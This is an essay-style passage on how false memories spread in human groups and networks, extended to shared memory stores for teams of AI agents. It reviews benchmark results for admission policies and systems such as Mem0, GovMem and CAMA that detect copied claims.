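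Abel and Bäuml, in *Social interactions can simultaneously enhance and distort memories* (2020), measured correction and contagion in the same groups. Each member of a three-person group studied 60 words. The other two members both saw 30 of these words, only one of them saw another 20, and neither saw the remaining 10. About 20 minutes later, some groups went through a list of old and new words and decided together which they had studied, with no instructions on how to settle disagreements. Everyone then took a test alone.

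Working together in groups of three improved people's memory of words they had studied, mainly those that all three had seen. It also led them to claim they had seen words that only their partners had seen, especially if both partners had seen them. This happened in free discussion, so avoiding turn-taking does not prevent contagion. The partners had studied these words, so the participants were wrong only in thinking they had seen them too. Groups that took individual tests before the discussion showed less contagion, as in Huff and colleagues' source tests but not their recall tests.

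*Measuring shared knowledge with group false memory* cites studies in which people were more confident in what a group had recalled than in what individuals had, even when the group was wrong. It also cites a study by Peker and Tekcan in which groups of friends recalled more false items than groups of strangers. If friends think alike, several of them will come up with the same false item and take their agreement as confirmation.

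### Chains of retelling

Everyone in a group has seen the original material, whereas only the first person in a chain has. Frederic Bartlett studied chains in *Remembering* (1932), using folk tales, accounts of sporting events and other material. The first person read a text and later wrote it down from memory, and each person after that did the same with the previous person's version.

Bartlett found that stories lost detail with each retelling, as tellers dropped what was strange to them or replaced it with something familiar. In retellings of "War of the Ghosts", for example, canoes became boats. He concluded that people reconstruct a memory rather than replay it, filling the gaps with what would make sense.

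A rough calculation shows how quickly detail could disappear. Weldon and Bellinger's students reproduced 47% of the statements in the same story when they recalled it alone. If every person in a chain kept that share of what they received, the third version would contain

0.47³ ≈ 0.10

or about 4 of the 42 statements. Three people who had all heard the original recalled 60% of it together. Real chains should do better than the calculation suggests, because a shorter and more conventional story is easier to remember. But nobody later in the chain can restore what an earlier teller left out. The third person, like agent C in the database example, cannot tell whether a detail came from the original or from somebody's attempt to make sense of it. A reconstructed story may even look more reliable than the original, because its oddities have gone.

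### Conversations in a network

Most communities are networks rather than single groups or chains. People talk to a few others, who talk to a few more, and the same story can reach someone by several routes. Psychologists study this by assigning conversation partners to members of a small community and measuring mnemonic convergence, or how similar the members' memories become.

Momennejad, Duker and Coman (2019), in *Bridge ties bind collective memories*, compute it from what people recall alone before and after the conversations. For each pair of people, they divide the number of items both recalled by the number that at least one of them recalled:

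similarity(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If A recalls items 1 and 2 of a story and B recalls items 2 and 4, they share one of the three items that at least one of them recalled, so their similarity is 0.33. The community's convergence is the average similarity over all pairs of members, including those who never spoke to each other. A community of 10 has 45 pairs, and one of 16 has 120.

Coman, Momennejad and colleagues (2016) introduced this approach in *Mnemonic convergence in social networks*, using communities of ten people. Everyone studied the same material and recalled it alone, then in conversations with three other members, one at a time, and finally alone again. The researchers arranged the conversations so that in some communities they mostly stayed within two clusters of five, while other communities had no clusters.

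The clustering coefficient measures this as the proportion of pairs of a person's partners who also talk to each other. Each of the ten people had three partners, who form three pairs, so each community had 30 pairs in total. In the clustered communities 12 of these pairs talked to each other, a coefficient of 0.40, and in the others none did. The clustered communities ended up with more fragmented memories, as their members came to agree more with their own cluster than with the other one.

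Forgetting, like learning, contributes to this convergence, as Geana, Duker and Coman explain in *An experimental study of the formation of collective memories in social networks* (2019). Suppose two people have read about a trip to Coney Island, on which someone ate ice cream and walked on the beach. If one mentions the ice cream, both will remember it better later. Both also become more likely to forget the walk, because thinking of one part of the trip makes related parts that nobody mentioned harder to recall. Conversation partners thus come to share gaps in memory as well as memories, and carry both into their next conversations.

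The order of conversations may matter too. Momennejad and colleagues placed 192 students in twelve communities of 16, each made up of four clusters of four. Everyone read a story with 30 critical details and had four short online conversations, three within their own cluster and one with a member of a neighbouring cluster. The outside conversation came first in half the communities and last in the other half. Convergence rose by 0.22 when the outside conversation came first and by 0.18 when it came last, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

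Starting with outsiders also made people more similar to the members of their own cluster. Within clusters, similarity rose by 0.27 when the outside conversation came first and by 0.21 when it came last. In Momennejad and colleagues' explanation, the four members of a cluster return from an early outside conversation with different details and have three rounds in which to share them. If the outside conversation comes last, they first agree among themselves, then each picks up something different from an outsider and has no time to pass it on. More rounds within the cluster should therefore reduce the difference, but the researchers did not test this.

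The order of conversations may also explain why clustering does not always fragment memory. Geana and colleagues varied clustering in communities of 16 but let the people who connected the clusters talk first. Convergence rose by 0.089 in highly clustered communities, compared with 0.040 in less clustered ones. Information from outside reached the clusters early, and the members then rehearsed it together. The comparison includes only nine communities, because the researchers excluded three in which several participants had recalled very little.

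Geana and colleagues expected more convergence where information could travel from one person to many others, but did not find it. Earlier work they cite suggests that one person's influence on memory reaches only about three conversations away. Luhmann and Rajaram (2015), in *Memory Transmission in Small Groups and Large Networks*, used a computer model to study influence over greater distances. They based simulated people on memory findings from small-group experiments, checked that groups of them reproduced collaborative inhibition and convergence, and then connected them in networks too large for a laboratory.

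Simulated people who never interacted but shared a neighbour had more similar knowledge than pairs with two people between them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Information Is Contagious Among Social Connections*, this indirect influence weakened with distance and levelled off after six steps. The simulation may show effects too weak to measure in a laboratory community of 16, so the simulation's six steps and the laboratory's three need not conflict. The simulation cannot show how far influence travels among real people, who differ in whom they trust and what they pass on.

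### Convergence without accuracy

A community's memories can converge while its members remember less. Suppose person A recalls items 1 to 4 of a story and person B recalls items 3 to 6. They share two of the six items, so their similarity is 0.33. If after some conversations both recall only items 3 and 4, their similarity is 1, the maximum. Each now remembers half as much as before, and together they recall two items instead of six.

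The choice of measure affects how much convergence researchers find. Geana and colleagues also count an item as agreement if both people have forgotten it, and divide by the total number of items studied. By this measure, two people who remember nothing agree perfectly. It can also rise simply because everyone remembers more. If people recalled items independently, each with probability p, the expected agreement between two of them would be

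p² + (1 − p)²

In the experiment by Geana and colleagues, average recall rose from 66% to 69%, which would raise this value by 0.021, from 0.551 to 0.572. That is about half of the observed rise in the less clustered communities, but under a quarter of the rise in the clustered ones. Conversations in the clustered communities seem to have changed which items people remembered as well as how many.

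These experiments provide little evidence about how false memories spread, because few occurred. Participants took turns in both, yet Momennejad and colleagues found distortions in less than 1% of the data, and distortions made up less than 5% of recalled items in the experiment by Geana and colleagues. The materials were clear and nobody had planted errors. Momennejad and colleagues' score also counts only the 30 details that were in the story. If everyone had come to believe that the story's stereo was a television, they would have scored zero on that item, and the shared mistake would not have counted as convergence.

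Valle and colleagues addressed this by scoring real words and lures separately, in communities of ten like those of Coman and colleagues. After the conversations, recall of real words had risen slightly more in the clustered communities (p = 0.053) and recall of lures slightly more in the unclustered ones (p = 0.056). These results only weakly support their conclusion that clustered communities strengthen true memories while unclustered ones produce more false ones. The tests also treat the 170 participants as independent, although they had influenced each other's memories within 17 communities, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

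Agreement on real words also rose more in the clustered communities, the opposite of what Coman and colleagues had found with a similar arrangement. Perhaps lists of related words produce different results from other material, but with so few communities, the difference could also be due to chance. The participants were mostly strangers typing to each other, and Valle and colleagues point out that a speaker's credibility, power and confidence affect contagion, citing a 2019 review by Maswood and Rajaram.

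In both kinds of community, members came to agree more on lures as well as on real words. They may not have got the lures from each other, since two people can each recall the same lure unprompted, as with the toaster. Valle and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the lures people came up with themselves from those a partner supplied. Even agreement between people who never influenced each other is poor evidence that a word was on the list, because they all studied the same misleading list.

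Princeton University's *Sharing stories synchronizes group memories* (2016) quotes Coman as suggesting that policymakers could use these findings to create convergent memories in communities affected by an epidemic. That could help if the memories are correct. A convergence score doesn't measure accuracy, so policymakers would also have to compare what people remember with what happened.

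## A team of agents with one shared store

Valle and colleagues could not tell whether people who falsely recalled the same word had got it from each other. Such questions are easier to answer for a shared memory store if its software keeps a log, as in Li and colleagues' test system. That system is the live half of their Correlated Promotion Benchmark, released in September 2026. "Promotion" is their word for admission, and "correlated" refers to the risk that several agents seem to support a claim when they have only copied one another.

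The benchmark also has a static half of 1,200 fixed cases, each with a claim, the evidence for it and the correct decision about whether to admit it. Only the live half, with six agents and six rounds, can show what a team does after a false claim is admitted.

### One claim from source to answer

One of the live scenarios is about the board of a fictional county called Croften. In round 2, agent 1 receives a web text saying that the board has appointed Petra Kyle as its new head, while agent 2 receives one that names Maro Dain instead. Neither agent sees the other's text. In round 4, agent 4 receives a document from a register saying that local records confirm Kyle's appointment. None of the agents has access to the scoring file, which lists Kyle as the right answer.

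In every round, each agent reads its own sources and the entries already in the store, then proposes claims to add, one sentence each. For every claim, it must name its sources and any shared entry it relied on. Suppose agent 2 proposes the sentence about Maro Dain. This is an honest error, since agent 2 correctly reports its source. If the admission policy lets the sentence in, all six agents can retrieve it from round 3 onwards. At the end, the consumer, which sees only the store, gets a question about the appointment and must answer in at most ten words or reply "unknown".

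Li and colleagues compute their measures from the log and the consumer's answers. Claude Opus 5 labels each candidate claim as true, false or neither. A claim is false if its sentence asserts the scenario's false statement, so a remark that two sources disagree about the appointment doesn't count as false. Two people labelled a sample of 120 sentences without seeing the model's labels, and their labels matched the model's in 87% and 88% of cases. The model missed more false claims than it wrongly added, so the counts of false claims are probably a little low. The false admission rate is the share of false candidates that the policy admitted, and the true admission rate is the share of true candidates that it admitted.

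Damage is the number of rounds in which the consumer reads the store while at least one false entry is available. If C is the set of rounds in which it reads, F the set of false entries and t(b) the round in which entry b entered the store, then

damage = |{ r ∈ C : t(b) < r for some b in F }|

If the policy admits the claim about Maro Dain in round 2, rounds 3 to 6 count, and the damage is four. A second false entry in round 4 would not change the damage, because those rounds already count. Damage measures only exposure, so it would still be four if the consumer ignored the entry. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the consumer's answer gives the false value.

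The experimenters ran 100 configurations of the live half with each of four models: three small open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B) and Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's commercial model. In each run, the same model played all six agents and the consumer. In 60 of the 100 runs, the sources reached different agents or arrived at different times, as in the Croften scenario. In the other 40, one agent received two sources for the same claim in the same round, which tests whether a policy can recognise a copy.

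### Five admission policies

The simplest policy admits everything. The majority vote admits a claim if a cited source supports it and nothing in view contradicts it. Despite its name, it does not poll the agents in the live half. The independence vote requires two supporting sources and counts near-identical texts as one. Under the model-as-judge policy, a model reads the claim, its sources and the existing entries, then decides whether to admit it. The source-type rule, which Li and colleagues call governance, admits a claim only if a recent source with an authoritative label, such as a register document, supports it and nothing contradicts it.

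These are the results, with the lowest and highest values among the four models:

| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Adoption (false answers) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independence vote | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
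| Source-type rule | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The last column covers only scenarios that contain a true answer. Even when the policy admitted everything, adoption stayed below 50%, partly because many runs had no false entry for the consumer to find. The store held a false entry in 62 or 63% of runs with the open models and in 50% with Claude, whose agents sometimes did not propose the false claim.

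A policy can refuse most false claims and still barely reduce the damage, as happened when the majority vote was used with agents built on Llama. These agents often repeated themselves, and when the policy admitted everything, they proposed 735 false claims in 100 runs, compared with 56 to 81 for the other models. The majority vote refused 89% of the false claims Llama's agents proposed, yet damage was still 98% of what it had been without any policy, and adoption fell only from 47% to 45%. The 65 false claims it admitted were enough to cause this damage, because most of those it refused only repeated something already in the store.

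The independence vote kept adoption low, mostly by keeping the store empty. It rejected a larger share of true claims than of false ones. In the 60 runs where agents did not receive pairs of sources, it admitted nothing with any of the four models, although some of those scenarios gave a second agent independent evidence for the same claim. This is probably because the policy evaluates one candidate at a time and each agent cites only what it has read itself, so no candidate cites both pieces of evidence. The consumer then has to answer "unknown" most of the time, which is safe but makes the store useless.

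Using a model as the judge is not clearly better. Qwen's judge admitted all 78 candidates in those 60 runs. Claude's judge roughly halved the damage done by claims from its own agents, but correct answers also fell, from 73% to 40%. In the static half, Claude wrongly admitted 8% of the claims it should have withheld, compared with 23 to 29% for the open models, but its overall accuracy was the lowest of the four because it kept more than half of all claims private. Li and colleagues conclude that Claude withheld more claims instead of telling good ones from bad. Llama's judge was an exception in the live half, where adoption fell from 47% to 22% and correct answers rose from 68% to 78%. It admitted true and false claims at almost the same rate, so admission rates alone don't explain this improvement.

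The source-type rule gave the best balance, but it depends on correct source labels. It led to correct answers in 90% of the scenarios with conflicting claims, like the Croften one, where an official confirmation arrives later. In scenarios where a later fact made sense only together with an earlier background fact, the rule admitted nothing and the consumer never answered correctly.

The static half suggests that all these rules leave useful evidence unused. Two simple statistical models, trained on the same kind of information the rules receive, decided correctly in about 65% of the test cases, compared with 37% for the best rule. But the models need all of a case's evidence at once, and a running team produces it gradually, so the experimenters could not use them in the live half.

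### The same claim in other words

In the runs with two sources, one agent receives a false claim together with a second text that repeats it. The second text is either a word-for-word copy, a reworded copy, or a reworded copy with an authoritative label. These are the adoption rates over all four models, with ten runs per model in each row:

| Second source for a false claim | Share everything | Independence vote | Source-type rule |
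|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word copy, web text | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded copy, web text | 85% | 68% | 0% |
| Reworded copy, register document | 85% | 75% | 70% |

The independence vote detects copies by their wording, so if a copy differs enough from the original, the policy counts it as a second source and admits the claim. Rewording doesn't affect the source-type rule, which does not check for copies, but the rule admits false claims that carry an official label. All the false claims it admitted in the main 100 runs came from the ten runs in which the experimenters had attached such a label. Its false admission rate of 12 to 16% therefore reflects how many of these runs the experimenters included. The rate would be higher in a store with many mislabelled sources and could be zero in a store with none.

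One remedy is to detect copies better. Li and colleagues tested the limit of this approach by giving an independence vote an exact record of which source had copied which, information that no real policy would have. The vote refused every copy, reworded or not, including copies of true claims. When a false claim had two sources that had not copied each other, the vote still admitted it in 95% of runs, because independent sources can both be wrong. It admitted true claims with two such sources in 90% of runs.

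A more realistic version used a language model trained to compare statements, and treated two texts as copies if the model found that each implied the other. It let through 10% of the reworded false claims and 15% of the reworded true ones, so comparing meanings works much better than comparing wording. However, Li and colleagues ran this version with only two models, and each percentage comes from a small sample of 20 runs.

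### Removing duplicates and checking consistency

Developers already use memory systems with some quality control, and Li and colleagues included parts of two of them in their test. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a store that a model updates each time new information arrives. The model extracts facts from a conversation and retrieves the ten most similar entries for each one. It then adds the new fact, merges it with an existing entry, deletes an entry that the new fact contradicts, or leaves the store unchanged.

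This process compares a new fact with the store's contents but doesn't check the evidence for either. If the store has nothing similar, the model adds the fact. If two claims conflict, the newer one replaces the older, whether or not it is true.

In the benchmark, Mem0 merged 86% of the entries from Llama's agents and 67% of those from Gemma's into existing ones. Most of these merges combined a false claim with the same claim already in the store, so the store became much shorter but not much more accurate. Compared with the ordinary store, adoption was higher with Qwen (51% vs. 45%), lower with Llama (41% vs. 47%) and Claude (43% vs. 44%), and the same with Gemma (32%). C would have found one note about the database instead of two, but the claim that the database was read-only would still have been in it.

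The other system, A-MemGuard, combines consensus checks over related memories with a store of past lessons to defend against malicious records and self-reinforcing errors, according to *MemLineage* (2026). Li and colleagues used only its consistency check, which compares a claim with its cited sources and the five most similar entries. The check refused 18% of the false claims from Llama's agents, 1% of those from Gemma's, and none of the others, so adoption hardly changed. With Claude, it kept about half of all claims private but refused no false ones. Every false claim came with a source that supported it, so the check found nothing inconsistent.

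The error in these scenarios always starts in a source, whereas agent A in the database example drew the wrong conclusion from a genuine error message. Checking A's claim that the database was read-only against that message might have exposed the mistake. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model recorded someone's plans in memory as something the person was already doing. The poor result for A-MemGuard therefore doesn't show that consistency checks fail against errors an agent makes when drawing a conclusion or summarising.

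### What a reader does with a false entry

In 553 of the tests, the store contained exactly one false entry and no true one when the consumer answered. The consumer stated the false value in 97 to 99% of these, depending on the model. *Memory Is a Derivation* reports similar figures from a different test, in which invalid retrieved memories produced misinformation in 100% of cases with a Gemma model and 96% with a Qwen model.

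These figures are much higher than those from the household scenes, where participants recalled about half of the expected objects that a partner had wrongly named. But the participants had seen the kitchen for themselves, while the consumer had seen only the store. Its instructions described the contents as "vetted beliefs", told it to use nothing else and left no room for explanation, so it could only repeat the entry or answer "unknown". It answered "unknown" in all 1,551 tests in which the policy had admitted nothing, rather than making something up. The result reflects how entries are presented, as plain sentences with no sign that they might be wrong, more than how gullible the model is.

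The consumer was in much the same position as an agent that joins a project months later and has only the notes. A false entry can become that agent's answer once it is admitted to the store and retrieved, even if no other agent repeats it.

The content of the scenarios was also invented, so the model could not know the answer from its training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much such knowledge helps in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, using 36 real facts from Wikidata. When all the records a model retrieved were false, it copied the false answer 71% of the time for the facts it knew least well and 41% for those it knew best. The rate was higher still for invented facts. A benchmark about real capital cities would therefore have produced lower adoption rates than the one about Croften. However, most of what a team of agents stores concerns a particular company, its software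 and its customers. A model can't know from its training whether A's database accepts changes, so the invented scenarios are fairly realistic in this respect.

A true entry next to the false one changes the consumer's answer. In 160 tests with one false entry and at least one true one, only 15% of answers gave the false value alone, and another 29% named both values. The models differed most in these tests. Qwen mentioned the false value at all in 60% of cases, Gemma in 43%, Llama in 33% and Claude in 16%.

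This protection seems to weaken when false entries accumulate. With three or more false entries next to a true one, the consumer gave only the false value in 42% of 24 tests. With two false entries, it did so in none of eight. These samples are small, and the tests are not independent because the same scenarios occur under different policies.

Li and colleagues tested stores with both kinds of entry only in the scenarios with conflicting claims, where an authoritative source later confirms the true one, and they acknowledge this limitation. In the Croften scenario, the text confirming the appointment includes the words "local records confirm". If an agent copied these words into the store, the consumer may have followed them rather than simply noticing that the entries disagreed. Two entries that each named a candidate without any confirmation might have produced quite different answers.

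### Does the error reinforce itself?

People who worry about shared memory often describe write-back as a loop that strengthens an error on each pass. Li and colleagues tested this by repeating 60 runs for Qwen and Claude with one change. The six agents could still write to the store but could no longer read from it, which makes write-back impossible. The policy admitted everything, and the consumer could still read the store.

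| | Qwen, agents read the store | Qwen, agents do not | Claude, agents read the store | Claude, agents do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims proposed per run | 1.3 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 2.2 |
| False claims proposed per run | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False entries in all 60 runs | 33 | 33 | 28 | 27 |
| Damage | 147 | 147 | 115 | 122 |
| Adoption | 30% | 25% | 27% | 23% |

When Claude's agents could not read the store, they made almost three-quarters fewer proposals, but the number of false entries fell by only one. Most of the proposals prompted by the store therefore did not restate false claims. The researchers had earlier counted every claim that cited a false source, which gave 324 claims from Claude in the 100 runs with no restrictions on admission. When they instead judged what each claim said, only 56 asserted something false. Many of the others were hedges or comments on the evidence.

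So the loop was neither necessary nor important for false claims in these runs. They came from the sources, usually in the first two rounds, and one entry was enough to give the consumer a false answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the loop adds agreement to false claims that are already there, while exposure changes little. Even that seems to overstate the loop's effect on the false entries, whose number hardly changed. When agents could not read, adoption fell by four or five percentage points, but that is only two or three runs out of 60, too few to tell whether the drop means anything.

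This doesn't refute the idea that errors reinforce themselves, because the test excluded the model that repeated false claims most. With nothing to stop them, Llama's agents added about 12 false entries to each run that had any. Yet the consumer's adoption rate was 47% with Llama, hardly higher than the 45% with Qwen, whose agents added one false entry per affected run. Models can differ for many reasons, but this comparison also suggests that more copies add little when no true entry competes with the first and the consumer already repeats it nearly every time. Copies could matter more when there is a competing true entry, and the 42% figure for three or more false entries suggests that they do.

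The choice of policy also meant that the loop could have little effect, because a claim that the store accepts at the first attempt needs no more support. Repetition might make a difference under a policy that counts support, but Li and colleagues did not run the test with one. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) proposes a method for weighing conflicting memories in which a source does not gain influence by having more entries derived from it. The method would be most useful where repetition affects the decision.

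It isn't clear how the missing test would come out. If the independence vote rejects a false claim, no agent can find it in the store and repeat it, so the loop never starts. The loop could start only if some version of the claim got in first, such as a cautious entry saying that one report names Maro Dain. Other agents could later restate that entry without the caution and cite it as support. Claude's agents wrote enough hedged sentences to make this possible, but the benchmark does not show that it happens.

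Time is another limit, since each run lasted only six rounds. Chen and colleagues followed a single agent for 150 steps as it answered questions from its own store and wrote every answer back as a new record. Their store never deleted anything. If it holds n records, a share f of them false, and the next record is false with probability G(f), then f changes on average by

Δf = (G(f) − f) / (n + 1)

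The share of false records in the store grows whenever the share among the agent's new records is higher. A small early surplus therefore reinforces itself, because it makes the agent more likely to retrieve and copy false records. In 220 runs that started with 90% false records, the store usually ended up either almost entirely false or largely free of errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the false records took over in all 20 runs. An admission check based on consistency made the problem worse, because it favoured whichever answer was already in the majority.

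So write-back can entrench an error when an agent returns to the same question again and again and has to write an answer every time. Agents in the benchmark of Li and colleagues were free to write nothing, and had no reason to return to Maro Dain once the store contained the claim. But the result of Chen and colleagues also depends on how their agent retrieved records. It retrieved them at random, whereas most stores rank them by similarity. When the researchers used a similarity ranking, the share of runs taken over by false records changed by 50 percentage points. Their result shows that the loop can be strong, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

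An error can also come back without anyone restating it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes "error reproduction", in which an agent stores a faulty rule, acts on it, and later infers the same rule from the record of its actions. In the database example, an agent that found customer phone numbers in B's separate file might conclude that the database does not accept changes, even if someone had deleted both notes.

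The evidence for this route is still indirect. Wang and colleagues found an association between earlier and later rules, which does not prove that one caused the other. They also tested agents on simulated science tasks, comparing those that stored only records of their past actions with those that also stored rules. Adding rules lowered the success rate of agents built on Llama-4-Scout from 20% to 7%, but raised that of agents built on Gemma-4-31B from 52% to 56%. Neither result isolates the effect of rules that an agent had inferred from its own mistakes.

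### What agents do not declare

The log does not record which entry a claim restates, so the benchmark relies on agents to declare it. If their declarations were reliable, a policy could trace a restatement to the original and avoid counting it as new support.

Qwen's agents declared nothing in the 60 runs with separate sources, but they may have had little to declare. They proposed slightly more claims when they could not read the store. They made false claims in 62 runs, but only one in each, so they evidently did not repeat one another's errors.

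The evidence is clearer for Llama's agents, which declared some of their copying but left out a great deal. In the 100 runs that admitted everything, a text search found 666 claims that contained the false value but named neither a source nor a shared entry. The search looked only for the value, so it may have included some denials, but the grader's count of 735 false claims confirms that repetition was common. Of the false entries, 82% had at least one later claim that declared them as its basis, compared with 1% for Qwen. That percentage doesn't measure how much copying went undeclared.

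Claude agents proposed about 500 claims in 60 runs when they could read the store and about 130 when they could not, so roughly 370 claims seem to have depended on reading it. The agents declared a shared entry for 189 claims, about half of that number. The other claims did not necessarily all restate an entry, because an agent may also read the store and add something missing from it. But a policy that relied on these declarations would probably have treated as independent many claims that agents proposed only after reading the store.

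## Copied claims counted as independent evidence

When an agent restates an entry without declaring it, one piece of evidence looks like two. Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, which means odds of 1 to 4, and an agent is three times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent report then triples the odds, so after three reports they are

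(1/4) × 3³ = 6.75

or a probability of about 0.87. If the second and third reports merely copy the first, they add nothing, because a copier repeats a false report as readily as a true one. The odds are then 3 to 4, a probability of about 0.43. A reader who takes the copies for separate reports will be confident of a claim that is more likely false than true.

With the same figures, if agent C's two notes about the database were independent, the probability that it is read-only would be 69%. Since B only built on A's note, the correct figure is 43%.

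A majority vote over entries also assumes independence. According to *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009), the value that most sources give is the most likely to be true when the sources are independent and equally accurate, and each is more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. Copying breaks the independence condition, and a source that many others copy can win the vote by itself. *Beyond Memory Majority* calls this a false majority.

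### Grouping reports before storing them

*When Not to Write Memory*, by Qi, Xu and Li, describes a way to catch such claims before they enter long-term memory. Their system, GovMem, runs as a separate agent that reads the other agents' traces, the logs of what they read and did. It collects observations with similar claims and keeps the record of where each came from. It then groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool, intermediate context or parent event, so that they don't count as separate votes. It also looks for counterevidence and checks where the claim applies, then admits the claim, rejects it or passes it to a person for review.

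Grouping by tool also covers cases in which no agent copied anything. If B had tried to change a row itself using A's login, it would have got the same error. B's report would have been a second observation, but both failures would have had the same cause, the missing permission. The two failures together would therefore be hardly better evidence about the database than one.

The researchers first tested GovMem on artificial claims, only some of which were fit to store. When they admitted claims by the number of observations behind them, 59.7% of the admitted claims did not belong in memory. GovMem reduced this to 4.0% and still admitted 96% of the claims that did belong, but it sent 15% of candidates for review. A rule that counted distinct sources instead of observations missed half of the good claims, and 62.5% of those it admitted were bad. The researchers acknowledge that the artificial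 claims contain the signals GovMem looks for, so this test shows that the method can work but doesn't measure how often it would.

The second test used 120 candidate memories from 79 recorded traces and some reports, all from the researchers' own project. Human annotators decided which were safe to store:

| Method | Unsafe claims among those admitted | Safe claims admitted | Candidates sent for review |
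|---|---|---|---|
| Number of observations | 44% | 100% | 0% |
| Check of source and scope | 37% | 99% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 10% | 97% | 38% |
| GovMem | 3% | 45% | 69% |
| Review of all dependent support | 3% | 88% | 49% |

Of the 120 candidate claims, GovMem admitted 31, only one of them unsafe, but left 83 for people to judge. The unsafe claim was among 35 candidates that the researchers had held out from development. GovMem admitted nine of those 35, so its error rate among the admitted claims was 11%, with a confidence interval from 0 to about 38%.

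The much simpler rule in the last row sends any claim whose support is not independent to review and applies the source and scope check to the rest. It was about as safe as GovMem, admitted almost twice as many of the safe claims and left people less to review. Qi and colleagues concede that GovMem does not beat it, though they think GovMem's detailed records could be useful for audits and for more selective automation later.

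In a subset of 83 candidate claims, annotators judged 15% of the 46 with independent support unsafe, compared with 84% of the other 37. The support for those 37 came from copied sources, shared prompts or tools, agents repeating themselves, or sources that were untrustworthy or unknown. But the instructions partly explain this difference, because they let annotators call a claim safe only if its support was independent or explicitly verified.

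The hardest test used 133 candidates selected from public records of coding agents at work. GovMem's grouping rule had admitted 72, another 11 had passed a separate verification check, and 50 were borderline. Two reviewers judged all 133 and resolved their disagreements. They found no candidate safe to store automatically, rejected 114, and left 19 for further review. Most of the apparent verification was standard output from testing software, lists of files, failed edits, or an agent's commentary on its own debugging.

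The selection favoured suspicious candidates, so the result doesn't mean that coding agents never produce anything worth storing. Copying was not the main problem, and counting sources correctly doesn't help if the text is a warning message or a description of one failed attempt.

Before they discussed the cases, the reviewers chose the same label for only 78 of the 133 candidates, or 59%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.208. This implies that they would have agreed on about 48% by chance. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a claim or keep it for review, and they never both called a candidate safe, so the low agreement hardly affects the main finding. But it does make human review, which GovMem relies on for most of its decisions, look less dependable as a safeguard.

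### Counting origins at retrieval

Lin and colleagues leave the copies in the store and correct for them when an agent looks something up. Their system, CAMA, takes the ten entries that best match a query and estimates how many independent sources they represent. A trained model divides each entry among up to six slots, each standing for one underlying piece of evidence. A recorded link between two entries makes the model more likely to put them in the same slot but doesn't guarantee it. Lin and colleagues want this flexibility because two notes from one report may repeat each other on one question and supply different facts on another.

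Let z(i, j) be the share of entry i that the model assigns to slot j. The presence of a slot is the largest share that any entry has in it, and CAMA scales the presences so that they add up to 1:

e(j) = max z(i, j) over all entries i

p(j) = e(j) / Σ e(k)

The effective number of independent sources is then

N = (Σ p(j)^α)^(1/(1 − α))

With α = 2, the value used in the experiments, this is 1 / Σ p(j)².

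Take five entries about the appointment in Croften. Four name Maro Dain and derive from one web text, while the fifth names Petra Kyle and has a separate source. If the model recognises this, it puts the four entries in one slot and the fifth in another. Both slots have a presence of 1, so each p is 1/2 and

N = 1 / (1/4 + 1/4) = 2

Ten more copies would not change N, because the formula uses the largest share in each slot, not the sum. But this depends on the model recognising every copy. If it mistakenly put half of one copy in a third slot, the presences would be 1, 1 and 0.5, and N would rise to about 2.8.

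The four-to-one vote is now one source against one, which removes the false majority but doesn't settle which answer is right. To choose between the answers, CAMA averages the support within each slot so that copies don't add weight. It then weights the slots by estimated reliability, which depends on whether the entries record direct observations, how reliable their writers have been, and what type of source they used.

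If this is not enough, CAMA can take up to three further steps. It can search again with a different query or follow a recorded link from an entry to the one it came from. In the database example, a link from B's note to A's would show that both have the same origin. If the store held a record of someone changing the database last month, a new search might find it.

For their experiments, Lin and colleagues took three existing tests of long-term memory and added reworded or summarised copies of some entries, as well as new independent entries. These are the results on one of them, MemoryAgentBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model. The lower rows show what happened when the researchers removed one part of CAMA at a time:

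| Method | Correct when copies of a false claim outnumber the true evidence | Answers changed by adding copies | Correct when the first search missed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 33.5% | 44.8% | 4.9% |
| Mem0 | 49.6% | 24.1% | 11.2% |
| MADAM-RAG | 60.7% | 15.3% | 14.1% |
| CAMA | 71.2% | 7.8% | 36.2% |
| CAMA without slots | 48.2% | 32.7% | 28.9% |
| CAMA without links as a guide to slots | 63.4% | 13.8% | 34.2% |
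| CAMA without following links | 64.8% | 15.2% | 27.1% |
| CAMA without new searches | 66.7% | 9.5% | 15.3% |

MADAM-RAG, the strongest competitor, uses several agents to retrieve and combine conflicting evidence. CAMA outperformed it on all three measures and on the other two memory tests. The slots account for most of CAMA's resistance to copies, and new searches account for most of its ability to find missing evidence. But CAMA still gave a wrong answer in 29% of the cases where false copies were in the majority, and in almost two-thirds of those where the first search had missed something. It also needed about four language model calls and 14,600 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per question, compared with one call and 3,200 tokens for ordinary retrieval.

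The test conditions were favourable because the researchers generated the copies themselves and recorded a link from each one to its original. Claude's agents in the running team declared only about half of the claims that seem to have depended on the store. The experiments without some of the links don't reproduce this situation, because CAMA could still either follow links or use them as a guide to slots. The copies were also restatements of an entry, which are easier to recognise than B's note, where the claim taken from A appeared only as the reason for a new conclusion about where to put customer data.

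### Before storing or when reading

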